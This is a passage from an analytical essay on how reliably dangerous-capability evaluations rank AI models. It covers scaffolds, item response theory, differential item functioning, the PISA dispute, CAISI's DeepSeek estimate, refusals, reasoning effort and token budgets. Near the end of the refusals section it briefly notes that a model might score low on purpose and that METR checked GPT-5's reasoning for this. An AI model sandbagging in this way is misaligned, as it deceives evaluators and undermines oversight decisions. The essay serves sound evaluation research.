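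All these results depend on which models the researchers compared. If the models in the earlier illustration were frontier models whose abilities varied half as widely, V_M would fall from 1 to 0.25. The reliability of the ranking would then fall from 0.62 to 0.29 with one scaffold, and from 0.85 to 0.58 with four. Low reliability may only mean that the models are too similar for the test to separate.

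The data also have many gaps. Only 9 of the 54 models appear on all nine benchmarks, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on just one. Many of those scaffolds were designed for the benchmark they appear on, so it is hard to tell how they would do on others.

### Other experiments with scaffolds

Experiments that run the same models in several scaffolds avoid many of these gaps, but their results differ on how much the scaffold matters. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds. On the harder tasks, the best and worst scaffolds were 28 points apart for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 but only 6 points apart for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Opus figure leaves out runs affected by a software fault, and counting them as failures reduces it to 14. On these tasks, a scaffold that divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater beat a simple loop for Anthropic's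 models, but not for Google's or OpenAI's. A comparison between companies could therefore depend on the scaffold. However, the simple loop had different tools from the other scaffolds, which may explain part of the effect.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models in four scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks. GPT-4o's success rate ranged from 40% to 67%, and the ranking of the models depended on the scaffold. But rerunning one model-scaffold combination unchanged gave different results on 2 of the 15 tasks, which moved the score by 13 points. With so few tasks, the changes in ranking could easily be due to chance.

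Studies of coding agents found smaller effects. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), changing the scaffold moved a model's pass rate by 0 to 8 points. It also changed the number of tokens per solved task by a factor of up to 40, so under a tight token budget, a scaffold that uses more tokens could lower a model's score. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) also found that the scaffold affected cost more than accuracy for open-weight models. But a small average effect does not guarantee that models keep their order, because a scaffold may help some models and hurt others.

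Starace also cites a 2026 study by Ndzomga that covered 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. The order stayed stable, while scores became harder to predict. This is the best evidence that rankings can stay the same when the scaffold changes. It does not necessarily contradict Hardy and colleagues, because a large pool may contain many pairs that are easy to rank.

Scaffolds may also change the order of models less in coding, since most coding scaffolds give the model similar tools, such as a terminal and a file editor, while web-browsing scaffolds can differ in how they present a page. But not every coding benchmark fits this pattern, as the reliability for models on SWE-bench Verified Mini was only 0.54.

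### Ranking a system or a model

An evaluator should decide whether to rank models or complete systems before choosing scaffolds. If a company sells an agent that customers can use only in the company's own scaffold, the evaluator should rank complete systems. This means testing the product as sold, including its tools and instructions. The evaluator doesn't need to know how the underlying model would perform in other scaffolds.

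Attackers who can download a model, or connect their own software to it, can choose the scaffold. The evaluator then needs to rank models across the scaffolds that attackers might plausibly use, such as popular public coding agents, specialised hacking agents and a simple loop that takes an afternoon to write. The choice of scaffolds matters because the reliability figure applies only to scaffolds like those in the sample.

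An average over those scaffolds can still understate what an attacker gets, because the attacker can try several and use the best one. Suppose model A scores 60 in each of three scaffolds, while model B scores 40, 45 and 80. A leads on average, 60 to 55, but an attacker who tries all three will choose B with the third scaffold. The evaluator should therefore report each model's best result as well as its average.

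An evaluator who compares models by their best results should try the same number of scaffolds on each model, because every extra scaffold gives a model another chance of a lucky high score. The evaluator should then run each model's best scaffold again on new tasks.

The choice of scaffold also affects comparisons with a reference model. A new model may score lower than a safe reference model in the developer's scaffold but higher in another. Adding tasks in the developer's scaffold would make the first result more precise but would not reveal the second.

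### Extending the method to dangerous capabilities

The Princeton benchmarks test general agent skills, not hacking or making biological weapons. The Harbor Index includes a cybersecurity benchmark, CyberGym, but it has only two tasks and the analysis required at least three. How much scaffolds change the order of models on dangerous tasks is still unknown.

The closest evidence comes from tests of safe behaviour. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calculated a generalizability coefficient for five models, four scaffolds and four safety benchmarks. The estimate was 0.25, but with only five models the 95% interval ran from 0 to 0.88, so the ranking could be anywhere from useless to very reliable.

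A study of hacking would need more models, including similarly capable ones whose order might affect a decision. Researchers would need to run every model in the same scaffolds and on the same tasks, because missing combinations make the sources of variation hard to separate. They would also have to repeat each run. Hardy and colleagues rarely had repeated runs, so they could not distinguish luck from a task that suits a particular combination of model and scaffold. Ten models, four scaffolds, 50 tasks and three attempts would take 6,000 runs, about a fifth of the number in the Princeton data. The tasks should be hard enough that the best models still fail some.

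The evaluator could then use the estimated variances in the formulas to predict the reliability of other designs before paying for them. Any additional money should go to new tasks if model-by-task variance dominates, or to another scaffold if model-by-scaffold variance dominates. Biology and each distinct hacking skill would need separate estimates, since scaffolds may not matter equally for finding a flaw and for exploiting it.

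In trials with people, results also vary with the participant. One model may be more useful to a novice who needs step-by-step instructions, and another to a graduate who asks precise questions. If each participant works with only one model, the organisers cannot tell whether a good result came from the participant's skill or from a model that suited that person. It would help to have each participant use several models on different tasks, as long as the organisers vary the order, because people learn as they go.

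## Checking that items work the same way for every model

A question can suit some models better than others, just as a scaffold can. The models' ranking then depends partly on how many questions of each kind the test's designers happened to include, and adding more questions in the same proportions does not remove this dependence. Psychometrics, the study of educational and psychological tests, calls each question or task an item and has methods for finding items that favor some test-takers over others.

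### Measurement invariance

A test has measurement invariance if subjects of equal ability have the same distribution of scores, whatever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a formal definition that Meredith published in 1993:

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ).

Here X is the set of item scores, ξ is the ability, g is the group, and F is the cumulative distribution of the scores. If an evaluator already knows a model's ability, knowing its group does not help predict its scores. The groups could be two developers' model families, or open and closed models.

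There are weaker grades of invariance. Suppose the score on item i is

X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i,

where the intercept α_i is the expected score at an ability of zero, the loading λ_i is how steeply the score rises with ability, and ε_i is noise. Each grade adds a requirement:

| Grade | What must be the same in every group | What evaluators can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items measure which ability | Only the structure of the test |
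| Metric | Also the loadings | Differences between members of the same group |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average scores of different groups |

Meredith's definition also requires the noise to have the same distribution in every group.

A test can fail to meet even the configural grade. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave a standard questionnaire to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 while prompting them to play various characters. People's answers to it fall into five clusters, one for each personality trait, but none of the models' answers did. On a similar questionnaire, the models also tended to agree both that they were extraverted and that they were introverted. These models are old and personality is not a capability, but a virology test could fail in the same way if its long questions measured knowledge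 in one model family and attention to long prompts in another.

Models can be ranked correctly despite some failures that make their scores incomparable. Suppose that, at capability ξ, one developer's models have an expected score of 50 + 10ξ and another's have 53 + 10ξ. Expected score differences between the two developers' models are then off by three points, and the second developer's models reach a fixed pass mark at a lower capability. But the expected scores misorder two models only when the first developer's model is truly ahead by less than three points.

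Unequal loadings distort scores more as ability increases, so the effect could be negligible among average models and still reverse the order at the frontier. For example, if one kind of model scores 50 + 10ξ and another scores 50 + 5ξ, where ξ is ability, then a model of the first kind with an ability of 1 scores 60. A better model of the second kind, with an ability of 1.5, scores only 57.5.

Even full invariance does not settle a threshold decision, because it does not show how much ability is dangerous.

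### Why difficulty cancels in the Rasch model

Item response theory estimates the ability of each subject and the difficulty of each item together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Its simplest version is the model of the Danish statistician Georg Rasch. If θ is a model's ability and b is an item's difficulty, the chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are then e^(θ − b). For models A and B attempting the same item,

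odds for A / odds for B = e^(θ_A − b) / e^(θ_B − b) = e^(θ_A − θ_B).

The difficulty b has cancelled out. If A has three times B's odds on one item, it has three times B's odds on all of them:

| Item | Model B | Model A | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 90% | 15 points |
| Medium | 50% | 75% | 25 points |
| Hard | 10% | 25% | 15 points |

The ratio of two models' odds of success stays the same as items get harder or easier, even though the gap in percentage points changes. An evaluator can therefore compare two models without knowing how hard the test is. The two models can also have taken different items, as long as results from other models link those items to one scale.

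Two models, A and B, are enough for a simple check. Among the items that only one of them solves, A should solve about three quarters, whatever the items' difficulty or subject. If A alone solves 30 web-security tasks and B alone solves 10, but for reverse engineering the counts are 12 and 24, a single difference in ability does not describe both results.

A more flexible version gives each item a discrimination, a positive number a that multiplies (θ − b). The logarithm of the odds ratio becomes a(θ_A − θ_B), so the size of A's advantage varies between items but its direction never reverses.

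### When total scores give the right order

The Dutch political scientist Robert Mokken showed in a 1971 book, *A Theory and Procedure of Scale Analysis*, how to build scales without choosing a formula for the chance of success. His monotone homogeneity model makes three assumptions:

- The items measure a single ability.
- Among subjects of the same ability, success on one item does not change the chance of success on another.
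- The chance of success on an item never falls as ability rises.

If a more able model is at least as likely as a less able one to solve every item, its expected total is at least as high on any selection of items. The items can differ in any other way. For example, one might be harder than another for weak models but easier for strong ones, which the Rasch model does not allow for.

Evaluators need to reason in the other direction, from the total to the ability. Grayson proved in 1988 that they can do this when each item is scored right or wrong. If you divide a stronger model's chance of getting a particular total by a weaker model's chance of getting it, the ratio never falls as the total rises, so a higher total is never weaker evidence of high ability.

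The guarantee does not extend to most tests with partial credit, as Hemker, Sijtsma, Molenaar and Junker showed in 1997. Suppose two models have these chances on a hacking task worth up to two points:

| Points | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 40% | 40% |

The stronger model is at least as likely to reach each level, and it averages 1.3 points against the weaker model's 0.9. But it is five times as likely as the weaker model to score exactly one point, and only equally likely to score two. So on this task, partial success is better evidence of ability than full success. Repeated runs and more tasks reduce the problem, because they bring each model's total closer to its expected value.

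The guarantee can also fail when tasks depend on one another, for example when a model cannot attempt the fourth step of an attack before finishing the third. Mokken's model also requires each item to have the same curve for every AI model, though curves can differ between items. If a question has one curve for one developer's models and another for a rival's, the total score can put the models in the wrong order.

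### An example of differential item functioning

Differential item functioning is the name for this failure. It occurs when an item is easier for one group than for another group of the same ability. Suppose models A and B are equally good at hacking overall, but each has a speciality:

| Type of question | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Web security | 62% | 50% |
| Reverse engineering | 50% | 62% |

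On a test with equal numbers of web security and reverse engineering questions, each model has an expected score of 56%. If 70% of the questions are about web security, A's expected score is 0.7 × 62 + 0.3 × 50 = 58.4% and B's is 53.6%, so A leads by 4.8 points. If 70% are about reverse engineering, B leads by 4.8 points, even though the models are the same and none of the questions are bad.

A larger test would make the false lead more convincing. With 100 separate questions for each model in the first mix, A comes out ahead about 75% of the time, and with 1,000, more than 98% of the time. If we checked the test by splitting it into random halves, their results would agree because each half would have about the same mix.

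Calling A and B "equally able" assumes that both types of question deserve the same weight. If most real attacks of concern went through websites, A would be the more dangerous model, and the 70/30 test might be right to rank it first. The evaluator therefore has to justify the mix of questions in terms of the harm the test is meant to assess.

Existing tests often mix subjects in proportions that are hard to defend for this purpose. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU has 303 chemistry questions and 1,763 law questions. A model that is better at law can therefore have a higher average than one that is much better at chemistry.

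### Finding the questions

An evaluator can look for these questions in six steps.

1. Define the groups before looking at the answers, for example by developer or by base model. With enough groupings to choose from, some question will always seem unfair to someone.
2. Choose anchor items, which should work the same way in every group, to put the groups on a common scale. Specialists can pick them, or the evaluator can take the items whose difficulty varies least.
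3. Estimate each remaining item's difficulty separately in each group. *Differential Item Functioning Among English Language Learners on a Large-Scale Mathematics Assessment* describes this as a popular approach with the Rasch model.
4. Subtract the difference that the anchors show, and compare what remains with its standard error.
5. Correct for the number of items tested.
6. Read the flagged items, then recalculate the order without them and with other mixes.

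Suppose a question has a difficulty of 0.2 for one family of models and 1.1 for another, on the log-odds scale. The anchor questions are on average 0.3 harder for the second family, because that family is weaker. Subtracting this from the 0.9 difference in difficulty leaves a shift of 0.6. If each estimate has a standard error of 0.2, the standard error of their difference is about 0.28, ignoring the error in the anchors. The shift is 2.1 times that, which would be significant at the 5% level if we tested only one question. But in a test with 200 sound questions, about ten would reach that level by chance.

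The result depends on the anchors. In the example of A and B, an evaluator who used the web-security questions as anchors would conclude that A is better and that the reverse-engineering questions unfairly favour B. An evaluator who used the reverse-engineering questions as anchors would conclude the opposite. The data show that the two types of question rank A and B differently, but not which type is unfair.

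Evaluators should therefore not delete every flagged item. They should remove a question whose answer leaked to one model family, but keep one that favours a family because its models know more about growing viruses.

The method also needs many models in each group, and there are few frontier models. With only two models of interest, it is more practical to run each task several times and compare the models by task type.

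Two models with the same total score can still answer many questions differently. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested 192 models on more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. A 40-item test could not separate 41 pairs of models, but the models in these pairs disagreed on a median of 1,052 questions.

Some disagreement is normal, since two models that each have an even chance on every question would disagree on about half of them. However, the researchers could detect changes to a model from its pattern of answers, which suggests that much of the disagreement is stable. Most of these benchmarks concern refusals and truthfulness, so the figures do not show how often dangerous-capability questions favour particular models.

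### The dispute over PISA rankings

The best-documented argument about rankings and unequal questions concerns the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which tests 15-year-olds in dozens of countries every three years. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs PISA and publishes the rankings, which ministers cite when they reform schools.

Students do not all answer the same questions. About half of those who took part in 2006 had no reading questions, and only about a tenth had all 28. The OECD used a form of the Rasch model to estimate what the results would have been if everyone had answered every question. According to Svend Kreiner, a statistician in Copenhagen who studied under Rasch, this works only if each question is equally difficult in every country.

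Kreiner found no question that met this condition in all 56 countries he examined. With his colleague Karl Bang Christensen, he then ranked the countries on different groups of the reading questions. TES's *Is Pisa fundamentally flawed?* (2013) reports how far a country could move depending on the group:

| Country | Highest possible rank | Lowest possible rank |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 2nd | 25th |
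| Denmark | 5th | 37th |
| Japan | 8th | 40th |
| United Kingdom | 14th | 30th |

Kreiner concluded that the rankings were useless. In 2011, Ray Adams, a technical adviser to the OECD, had answered an earlier version of this criticism by saying that Kreiner had picked small groups of questions that showed the most variation. Kreiner and Christensen responded by using PISA's own groupings, and the ranks still varied widely.

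Andreas Schleicher, then the OECD's deputy director for education, objected in TES's *Attacks on Pisa are entirely unjustified* (2013) that the analysis used one of 13 test booklets, with as few as 250 students in some countries, whereas PISA tests at least 4,000 in each. Small samples and short tests would change countries' ranks even if every question were fair, so the ranges in the table overstate the effect of unfair questions.

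Schleicher also argued that the variation is real. Countries that teach more algebra do better on algebra questions, and a test without such differences could cover only what every country teaches in the same way. In PISA, an international framework sets how much each part of a subject counts. Schleicher's argument is a good reason to include the questions, but the ranking then depends on the agreed mix. The argument also does not justify a statistical model that assumes there is no such variation. According to Plus, a mathematics magazine, the statistician David Spiegelhalter agreed with Kreiner that nobody knows what effect the flawed model has on the estimated scores.

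FFT Education Datalab's *Is PISA fundamentally flawed because of the scaling methodology used?* (2019) describes a later test of that effect, which re-analysed the 2015 data for OECD countries. The re-analysis gave some questions more weight than others, left out those that students had not reached, and changed the questions' difficulties. Most of the correlations between the countries' original and new results were around 0.99. This suggests that the broad order does not depend on the exact model, although neighbouring countries can still swap places when the correlation is that high.

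The OECD has since relaxed the assumption of equal difficulty. Its *Annex A6. Are PISA reading scores comparable across countries and languages?* explains that, for the 2018 results, when a question did not fit the international pattern in some country, the OECD usually gave it a separate difficulty there. The answers then helped to estimate results within that country but no longer linked the country to the others. In 58 of 79 countries and economies, more than 85% of the reading items kept their international values.

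In Viet Nam, only 50–60% of the older items worked the same way as in other countries. Vietnamese students did much better on multiple-choice questions than their written answers would suggest, and the OECD thought the most plausible explanation was coaching on similar questions. It decided that Viet Nam's results could not be placed on the common scale. An evaluator might likewise leave a model off the common scale if its developers had trained it heavily on one test format.

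The OECD also checked how much a country could gain from a favourable test. For each country, it selected the 77 of 115 science items on which that country did best compared with the international average. The gain was small relative to the overall differences between countries, and smaller still when the OECD selected only from items that worked normally in that country. Kreiner's conclusion is therefore too strong for countries whose scores are far apart.

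But questions that work differently across countries are still common. *Detecting Differential Item Functioning across Multiple Groups Using Group Pairwise Penalty* examined 19 science items from the same year in ten countries and economies and found some differential functioning in all 19. This makes the OECD's practice of publishing a range of ranks for each country more defensible than publishing a single rank. In 2009, for example, the OECD placed the United Kingdom between 19th and 27th for reading.

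### CAISI's estimate of DeepSeek's lag

The US government's CAISI applied the same kind of scale to AI. In an evaluation published on 1 May, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the leading American models. The comparison used 35 models and 16 benchmarks in five areas: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

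CAISI fitted the one-parameter version of item response theory, which has the same formula as the Rasch model. It then converted abilities to a scale on which 200 points mean three times the odds of solving a given task:

| Model | Estimated score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 | ± 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 | ± 27 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 | ± 28 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 | ± 46 |

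Opus is 199 points above DeepSeek, so it should have about three times DeepSeek's odds of success on every task. GPT-5.5 is 460 points above DeepSeek, so it should have 3^(460/200), or about 12.5, times the odds. If DeepSeek has a 50% chance on a task, the fit predicts 75% for Opus and 93% for GPT-5.5.

CAISI converted points to months by comparing DeepSeek with the American frontier over time. DeepSeek performed similarly to GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. If the frontier rose from about 800 to 1260 in those eight months, it gained almost 60 points a month, so an error of 28 points in DeepSeek's score would equal about half a month of frontier progress.

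The choice of benchmarks matters much more than that. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own technical report, the model looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmark suite in advance, which protects against choosing benchmarks for their results. The suite also included private tests, whose answers are less likely to have leaked, but outsiders cannot check those tests for faults or for tasks that favour particular models.

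The published scores suggest that the gap between models is not constant, at least for Opus and DeepSeek. Opus is well ahead on the cybersecurity benchmark (46% against 32%), on the abstract reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2 (63% against 46%) and on PortBench, CAISI's own software test (60% against 44%). DeepSeek is one to five points ahead on all three mathematics contests and on FrontierScience, a set of expert-level science problems. These small leads could be due to chance, but if DeepSeek had a third of Opus's odds of success on every task, it should not be ahead on four of the nine benchmarks.

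The order of these two models therefore depends on the mix of benchmarks, as in the web-security example. CAISI gives equal weight to the five areas and to each benchmark within an area, so ARC-AGI-2, the only abstract reasoning benchmark, counts as much as the three mathematics contests together. Equal weights are reasonable when nobody has a better choice, but an evaluator interested mainly in mathematics and science might rank DeepSeek level with or above Opus. GPT-5.5's lead over DeepSeek is much less sensitive to the weights, because GPT-5.5 scores at least as high on all nine benchmarks.

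DeepSeek's cybersecurity score also depends on the fit, because CAISI ran only some of the tasks and used item response theory to estimate the results on the rest. This is legitimate if each task is equally difficult for every model, but the estimate will miss any unusual strengths DeepSeek has on the tasks CAISI did not run.

Several other features of the method are open to objection:

- The formula has no allowance for guessing, although a model that knows nothing will still get about a quarter of four-option questions right. This should affect the weak models in the pool much more than the leaders.
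- The formula assumes that all tasks separate strong models from weak ones equally sharply.
- CAISI ran the agent tasks in one simple scaffold. This treats every model alike, but one of them may suit that scaffold better.
- CAISI belongs to one of the two governments whose industries it is comparing, so independent replication would be valuable.

Each of these faults could move the eight-month estimate in either direction, so they don't show that it is too high. But the estimate is an average over five areas, and a government deciding whether to worry about Chinese hacking models should look separately at the cybersecurity results, in which DeepSeek was level with GPT-5.4 mini.

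### Questions in other languages

Translating a test is a natural way to make a variant, provided the translated questions work like the originals. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested this on two benchmarks. They gave 102 models school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and 103 models a selection of MMLU questions in seven.

Question difficulty carried over only partly between languages, with an average rank correlation of about 0.5 between pairs of languages on both benchmarks. For the mathematics problems, the correlation ranged from 0.72 for German and Russian to 0.19 for French and Telugu. Difficulty was more consistent for science and medicine questions than for those in the humanities, business and social sciences, which is mildly encouraging for translating biology tests.

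Dhar and colleagues tested for differential item functioning, using as anchors the quarter of the items whose difficulty rank varied least across languages. After adjusting for the overall difficulty of each language, they found a significant shift from English in 48% of the tested mathematics items and 32% of the MMLU items. In Swahili, the figures were 63% and 69%. The average shift among the affected items was equivalent to changing the chance of a correct answer by about 38 percentage points. These figures may be somewhat high, because choosing the most stable items as anchors leaves the less stable ones to test.

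The order of the models was much more stable across languages than the difficulty of the items. The researchers used the one-parameter model to select half of the questions in one language, and compared the models' order on that half with their order on the whole benchmark in another language. For models that they had not used to select the questions, the median rank correlation was 0.95 for mathematics and 0.88 for MMLU.

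The two findings are compatible because the groups in this study are languages, not models. If a mistranslation makes a Swahili question harder for every model, their order can still stay the same. The order would be less reliable if evaluators tested one model in English and another in Swahili, or if some models were much better at Swahili than others. For example, Chinese models might have an advantage on questions in Chinese, but the study did not test this.

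The study tested only models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, so its results provide little evidence about closely matched frontier models. They do suggest caution when choosing questions for a short test. On MMLU, selecting questions by discrimination as well as difficulty preserved the models' ranking less well, because questions that separated models sharply in one language often failed to do so in another.

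### Whether methods for testing people suit AI

Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests. They compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where the device may show a number even though the robot has no pulse. Designers choose a test's questions and interpret its scores for a particular population, so the same score may mean something different outside that population.

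Some common claims about dangerous capabilities assume that a test measures the same thing in people and models. For example, a virology exam can serve as a rough sign of a student's practical skill because students who pass have usually also spent time in a laboratory. A model can pass without that experience. Equal scores of 80% therefore don't show that a model is as capable as a graduate unless someone has demonstrated invariance between people and models.

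Sühr and colleagues object to giving AI models human tests, but they want researchers to use psychometric methods to build tests designed for AI. They also accept that leaderboards are useful for ranking models, as long as nobody treats the scores as measurements of a trait such as intelligence.

They do doubt that rankings carry over from one task to another when models were trained differently, and say that rankings are stable only when all the models learned from the same data. This is too strong as a general rule, because language models with very different training data stayed in nearly the same order when Lunardi and colleagues reworded the questions and when Xiao and Cheng used newly written ones. But differences in training are still a plausible reason for models with similar scores to switch places.

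Choosing a population is a harder problem for item response theory. Psychologists can define one, such as English-speaking adults, and draw a sample from it. Sühr and colleagues point out that there is no agreed equivalent for AI. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face, lists about 4,500 models, but many are versions of a few base models. An item's estimated difficulty depends on which models the evaluator includes. Evaluators may also have to estimate it again when developers change how they train their models.

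## Giving every model an equal chance to show its ability

Even if every item works the same way for every model, the ranking can be wrong because the evaluators may have brought out one model's full ability but not another's. Elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do, includes writing good prompts, supplying tools, allowing enough computing power and dealing with refusals.

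Poor elicitation doesn't change the models' order if it lowers every score by the same number of points. But suppose model A's true level is 60 and poor elicitation lowers its score by 12 points, while model B's true level is 55 and its score falls by only 3. B then scores 52 and A scores 48, so their order is reversed. A longer test would not correct this, because the evaluators would be just as bad at getting A to solve the new tasks.

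### Unequal preparation for the test

Hardt's remedy for unequal preparation is to give every model the same training before the test. Zhang and colleagues did this with 61 downloadable models from six families on 24 general benchmarks covering language, common sense, science, mathematics and medicine.

They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark, training it further on up to 50,000 practice examples. They tried three training settings and kept the version that did best on a separate set of questions. This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. They then ranked the models on each benchmark's test questions and calculated Kendall's τ for all 276 pairs of benchmarks.

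| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Average τ, all pairs of benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| τ between the two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| τ between the two medical benchmarks | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| τ between the two science benchmarks | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Variation that one dimension explains, all models | 70% | 86% |
| Variation that one dimension explains, Qwen models only | 74% | 93% |

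Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. An average τ of 0.52 means that two benchmarks rank about 24% of model pairs in opposite orders, and 0.76 means about 12%.

The last two rows come from a matrix of each model's score on each benchmark. Principal component analysis finds the one number per model that accounts for as much of the variation in this matrix as possible. If one number accounted for all of it, and a higher number meant a higher score on every benchmark, all the benchmarks would rank the models identically. After fine-tuning, the scores came close to this.

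Fine-tuning might have removed unfair head starts, or it might have made the models artificially alike. To distinguish these explanations, Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model predicted text written in 2025, after the model's release. For base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, the ranking on this measure before fine-tuning agreed well with the benchmark rankings afterwards (an average τ of 0.78). This suggests that fine-tuning revealed an existing order. The evidence is weaker for models trained to follow instructions, the kind most people use, whose average τ was only 0.51.

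The study was also limited to models with at most 14 billion parameters. The researchers excluded six benchmarks because of anomalies during fine-tuning, such as a failure to improve more than a fifth of the models, so the results apply to tests on which fine-tuning works.

The choice of training data also matters. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned a small mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four collections. Its accuracy on a set of competition problems varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection. Even if an evaluator gives every model the same training, that training may suit some models better than others.

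### Present ability and potential

Zhang and colleagues distinguish a model's performance as it stands from its potential, which is what it can achieve after adaptation. Train-before-test measures potential. The two can give different orders:

| | Score now | Score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 65 |
| Model B | 45 | 75 |

If a company keeps a model's weights closed, outsiders can use only the version it offers. Whether to offer that version depends mainly on present ability, so model A deserves more concern. Potential still matters if customers can fine-tune the model or someone might steal the weights.

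If the company instead publishes the weights, anyone can fine-tune the model, and the company cannot recall the copies. Model B then deserves more concern, even though it scores 15 points lower today. Testing the models without fine-tuning them would rank them in the wrong order for this decision.

Train-before-test only approximates what an attacker could achieve. A well-funded group could do much more than briefly train a model on practice questions, while a lone attacker might not have suitable training data. For a decision about open weights, evaluators would do better to fine-tune each model on data that a plausible attacker could get. They would have to do this securely, because successful fine-tuning would make the model more dangerous. Outside evaluators often cannot fine-tune closed models at all, since some developers do not easily allow it.

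### Refusals

A capable model that refuses dangerous tasks can look weak. Suppose model A refuses 40 of 100 hacking tasks and solves 36 of the other 60, while model B attempts all 100 and solves 45. B leads by 45% to 36% if the evaluator counts refusals as failures, but A leads by 60% to 45% if the evaluator leaves them out.

Both methods can mislead. Counting refusals as failures treats unwillingness as inability, but leaving them out assumes that A would do equally well on the tasks it refused, which may be the hardest. The results show only that A could solve between 36 and 76 of the tasks. B's 45 lies within that range, so we don't know which model ranks higher.

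One remedy is to test models with safeguards off, using "helpful-only" versions that developers have not trained to refuse harmful requests. This is the most direct way to measure ability and the right choice for open-weight models, because people who download a model can train it to stop refusing. But outside evaluators need the developer's cooperation to get such a version, and the comparison becomes less fair if they get one from some companies and not others. Any extra training used to make the helpful-only version might also change the model's ability.

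The other remedy is to report refusals separately. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026) tested 31 configurations, each a model at one effort setting, on 100 web-security exercises. It left 11 unranked because safety refusals had stopped each of them in more than 10 exercises. The 20 ranked configurations had only one refusal among them, so refusals hardly affect their order. However, any of the 11 unranked configurations could be more capable than the leader, Claude Opus 5, which solved 22 exercises.

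Reporting refusals separately is useful even when a helpful-only version is available, because a company deciding whether to offer a model needs to know how the safeguarded version behaves. But a low score with many refusals should not count as evidence that the model lacks the skill.

A model might also score low on purpose. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, checked GPT-5's written reasoning for signs of this (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025).

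### Reasoning effort

Many models have a setting for how much they reason before acting. *Claw-Eval*, a benchmark for AI agents, shows how much this can matter. *Claw-Eval* (2026) ran two models at three settings on 161 general tasks and reported the share that each model solved in all three attempts:

| Setting | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 57.8% | 32.3% |
| Medium | 61.5% | 34.2% |
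| High | 60.2% | 55.9% |

GPT-5.4's lowest score is higher than Gemini's highest. But a third model that scored 45% would rank above Gemini at the medium setting and below it at the high one.

Using the same setting for every model does not guarantee equal effort. In BB Arena's results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol solved 5 exercises, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 12. Both ran at "high" effort, but the newer model used 89 million tokens in total and the older one used 241 million. GPT-6 Sol may be worse at these exercises, or it may have stopped too early. It had no recorded refusals, so counting refusals would not distinguish between these explanations.

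### How a larger budget can reverse the order

An agent can use extra tokens to try another approach or recover from a mistake. The UK AI Security Institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled.

Suppose two models have these success rates, in percent, where T is the budget in millions of tokens:

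A = 30 + 10 log₁₀ T

B = 20 + 20 log₁₀ T

| Budget per task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 30% | 20% |
| 2.5 million | 34% | 28% |
| 10 million | 40% | 40% |
| 50 million | 47% | 54% |
| 100 million | 50% | 60% |

Each doubling of the budget adds about 3 points for A and 6 for B. The lines cross where 30 + 10 log₁₀ T = 20 + 20 log₁₀ T, at 10 million tokens. An evaluator with a limit of 2.5 million tokens would rank A first, and one with a limit of 50 million would rank B first. Both results would be correct for their budgets, but the first would be a poor guide to what a well-funded attacker could do.

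Such reversals occur in practice. In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) gave four downloadable models between 64 and 4,096 tokens per question. With 256 tokens, Llama 3.3 70B led GPT-OSS 20B by 62.4% to 48.6% on school mathematics problems. With 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS 20B led with 94.9%, and no other model exceeded 91.7%.

Part of this comes from scoring unfinished answers as wrong, which favours models that write shorter answers. On competition mathematics with a budget of 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS led on the full set, but Qwen-3 32B led on the questions that all four models finished. These budgets are also far smaller than those in agent tests.

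A larger token budget does not always help. Even after excluding unfinished answers, Guedes de Souza and Panisson found that on 3–19% of questions, models answered correctly at one budget but incorrectly at some larger one. The affected questions mostly differed between models, so removing a few bad questions would not solve the problem.

### Drawing the budget curves

Evaluators do not have to run a separate test for every budget. They can run each model with a large budget and record when each attempt first succeeds. If N is the number of attempts, the success rate at a budget of t tokens is

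S(t) = (attempts that succeeded within t tokens) / N.

*Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, recommends imposing the lower budgets afterwards in this way so that every point on the curve comes from the same attempts. One weakness is that an agent might have worked differently if it had known it had little time.

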